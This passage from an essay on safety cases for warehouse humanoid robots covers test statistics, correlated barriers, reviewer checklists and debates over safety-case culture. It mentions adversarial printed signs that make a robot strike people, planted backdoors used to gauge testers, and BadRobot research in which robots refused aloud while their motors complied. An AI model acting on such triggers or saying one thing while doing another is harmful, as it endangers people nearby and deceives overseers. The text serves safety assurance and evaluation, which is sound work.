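The division into routes also has a defeater, because the list may be incomplete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He considers them a large improvement but thinks they rely too much on listing risks, and he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The warehouse could pay outsiders to spend two days a year looking for another route, and leave the defeater open even if they find none.

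### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose staff run 300 stop drills and the robot stops every time. If it fails with probability p in each drill, and the drills are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest plausible failure rate is conventionally the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = about 0.01

The company can then state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of stops fail. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

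A 1% bound for one robot allows a much higher risk across the fleet. If an intruder took over all 50 robots, and each had an independent 1% chance of not stopping, the chance that at least one would carry on would be about 40%.

One failure in 300 drills raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team then needs roughly 470 drills in total to bring it back to 1%. A team that discards the failed drill as a "set-up error" therefore claims more than its evidence supports.

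The warehouse can collect stops with little extra work by ending every shift with one. If staff switch off the "continue" signal instead of telling the robots to park, 50 robots produce 50 stops a day, or 300 in six days and 30,000 in 600 days. However, an update to the stopping software restarts the count. With an update every three months, each version would gather about 4,500 stops, enough for a bound of about 1 in 1,500. The evidence can build up for longer if the stopping software runs on its own computer, which ordinary updates don't touch. End-of-shift stops are easier than real ones, so staff still need drills that stop a robot halfway through a step with a box in its arms.

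The trials also have to be independent. Suppose staff run their 300 drills on only 10 of the 50 robots, 30 times each, to check for a wiring error that makes a robot fail every time. Repeating the drill on a correctly wired robot gives no new information about this error. At the same 95% confidence, the results can't rule out that as many as 11 of the other 40 robots have it. Running six drills on each of the 50 robots would take the same effort and find every robot with the error.

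The same arithmetic applies to working hours. The hospital's ladder required 4,200 hours of work before the robot could go online. If no serious fault occurs in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,400 hours. Fifty robots each working eight hours a day work a total of 400 hours a day, so at that rate the fleet would have a serious fault every three or four days. To show that it has fewer than one a year, the fleet would have to run for three years without a serious fault.

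Few companies will wait three years, so most of the support for the safety case has to come from the design. Feakins and colleagues make this point about aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. In the warehouse, the absence of a Bluetooth chip is better evidence than any number of days without a Bluetooth attack.

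### When an attacker chooses the conditions

A bound on the failure rate from random tests applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose one printed sign in a million makes a robot swing its arm at the nearest person. Testers who try 30,000 random signs have about a 3% chance of finding one. They will probably report, correctly, that fewer than 1 random sign in 10,000 is dangerous. But an attacker with a copy of the model can try out signs on it in advance, as with updates, and print only one that works, so the failure rate during the attack is close to 100%.

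Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart because the two fields differ in important ways. The warehouse's top claim concerns an attacker, so most of the case is about security. Failure rates are useful for little besides the stopping claim, where the causes of failure are worn parts and dead batteries rather than someone planning an attack.

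For the other claims, the company should report how hard testers tried to disprove them. "Four testers with the model's weights spent 20 days looking for a sign that would get past the checking program, and found none" is evidence about attackers with similar skill and time, but nobody can convert it into a percentage. The result would be more convincing if the testers had found two such signs in the first week and then found no more after the company fixed the program, because a team that never finds anything may not be very good.

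The company can also measure the testers' skill by planting ten backdoors in a copy of the model without revealing the triggers. If the testers find eight of them but none in the real model, that is some evidence that the real model has no backdoors, but it is almost no evidence if they find only one of the ten. Even finding all ten wouldn't prove the real model has none, since a real attacker may hide a trigger better than the company did.

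### Two barriers with one key

Owners like to multiply. If there is a 1% chance in a year that a malicious update gets past the import checks, and a 1% chance that the stop fails when somebody needs it, the chance of both looks like 1 in 10,000. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has)

The second factor is still 1% only if the barriers have nothing important in common. Suppose the maker signs software for the main computer and the safety computer with the same key, and theft of that key accounts for half of each barrier's 1% chance of failure. A thief with the key defeats both barriers at once, so the chance that both fail is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying.

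A shared supplier can do the same damage without any theft. If the same engineers wrote the AI model and the program that checks its actions, they may have made the same mistake in both. Shared tests also cause trouble, and the RobotCorp list includes a defeater in which two claims depend on the same substitute for a real test.

To look for such links, a reviewer can list each barrier's maker, key holder, power source, software and tester. Any name that appears twice is a defeater for the multiplication. The warehouse could use a separate key and supplier for the safety computer. If it can't separate the barriers, it should claim no more than the better barrier achieves alone, which here is 1 in 100.

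### Faults a reviewer should look for

A well-written safety case can still rest on weak evidence. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* recommends judging the document and the evidence separately, because a clear document may rely on evidence that outsiders can't see. For example, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross set capability limits, which would be based partly on how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

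This checklist is for the warehouse, but most of it would suit any isolated robot:

- The case describes the robots as "air-gapped" and includes no measurement. Ask for the date of the last radio test, and for the result of plugging a laptop into the dock and trying to reach an outside server.
- The evidence comes from an older software version. Compare the version number on every test report with the one on the robots today. Ando proposes attaching the model version to every action a robot's AI suggests, which would make this easy to check in the logs. He also warns that existing standards don't settle how to argue that a robot is still safe after a model update.
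- The supplier ran all the tests. Ask for at least one that the supplier didn't design and didn't know about beforehand.
- There is no trigger for withdrawal. The case should name the events that cancel it, such as a failed stop or an unlisted radio signal, along with the person who then takes the robots out of service and the time allowed.
- The tests count what a robot said and ignore what it did. The Robot Report describes research called BadRobot, in which robots sometimes refused a dangerous request aloud while their motors carried it out.
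- A supplier has reported a fix, and nobody else has confirmed it.
- Somebody has multiplied failure rates without listing what the barriers share.
- Every defeater is closed. In a case this complicated, that usually means the writer stopped looking.
- No named person has accepted the remaining risk.

The reviewer must also be free to report bad news. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. Thezvi thinks the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, but a warehouse would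 benefit from getting the same terms from a robot maker.

### Discipline or decoration?

Critics suspect that people write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. The most damaging evidence comes from the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

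Safety cases have critics in AI too. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern is understandable, because somebody whose job is to argue that a robot is safe will look for supporting evidence and may stop once they find it.

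Feakins and colleagues give the best defence. They accept that a bad case can be "paper safety", their term for a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion already reached. But they think Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases that developers write after finishing a system, when the only question left is whether to release it. In a proper case, the work starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use, and much of it is collecting evidence about risks. They work in the field whose methods they recommend, and they don't compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Still, the Nimrod fits their account well, since its safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

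OpenAI's mistaken assumption that its model couldn't reach the live internet supports arguments both for and against safety cases. Writing the assumption into the safety case evidently didn't lead anyone to test it well enough. But a written assumption gives reviewers something definite to test, and OpenAI could afterwards identify which step had been wrong.

Good documents may also achieve little in a bad organisation. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, blames the problem on culture more than on particular rules, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from those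 industries, which both use safety cases, so his criticism doesn't count against the method.

Dissent reports are especially vulnerable to a bad culture, because people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to write frank ones. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI's decision to fire them has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. This is one side's account of a dispute with a former employer. The warehouse should give the dissent report to someone whose job and contract don't depend on the manager who wants the robots running.

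For a single warehouse, the timing of the safety case probably matters most. If the company buys 50 humanoids in March and commissions the case in June, the writer can hardly conclude that it should have bought something else. If the work starts before the purchase, the company might choose a different maker after learning that one key signs the software for both computers. A reviewer can therefore ask for the earlier drafts and a list of what changed because of them. If the robots, the building and the opening date stayed the same from the first draft to the last, the case probably did not influence the decision.
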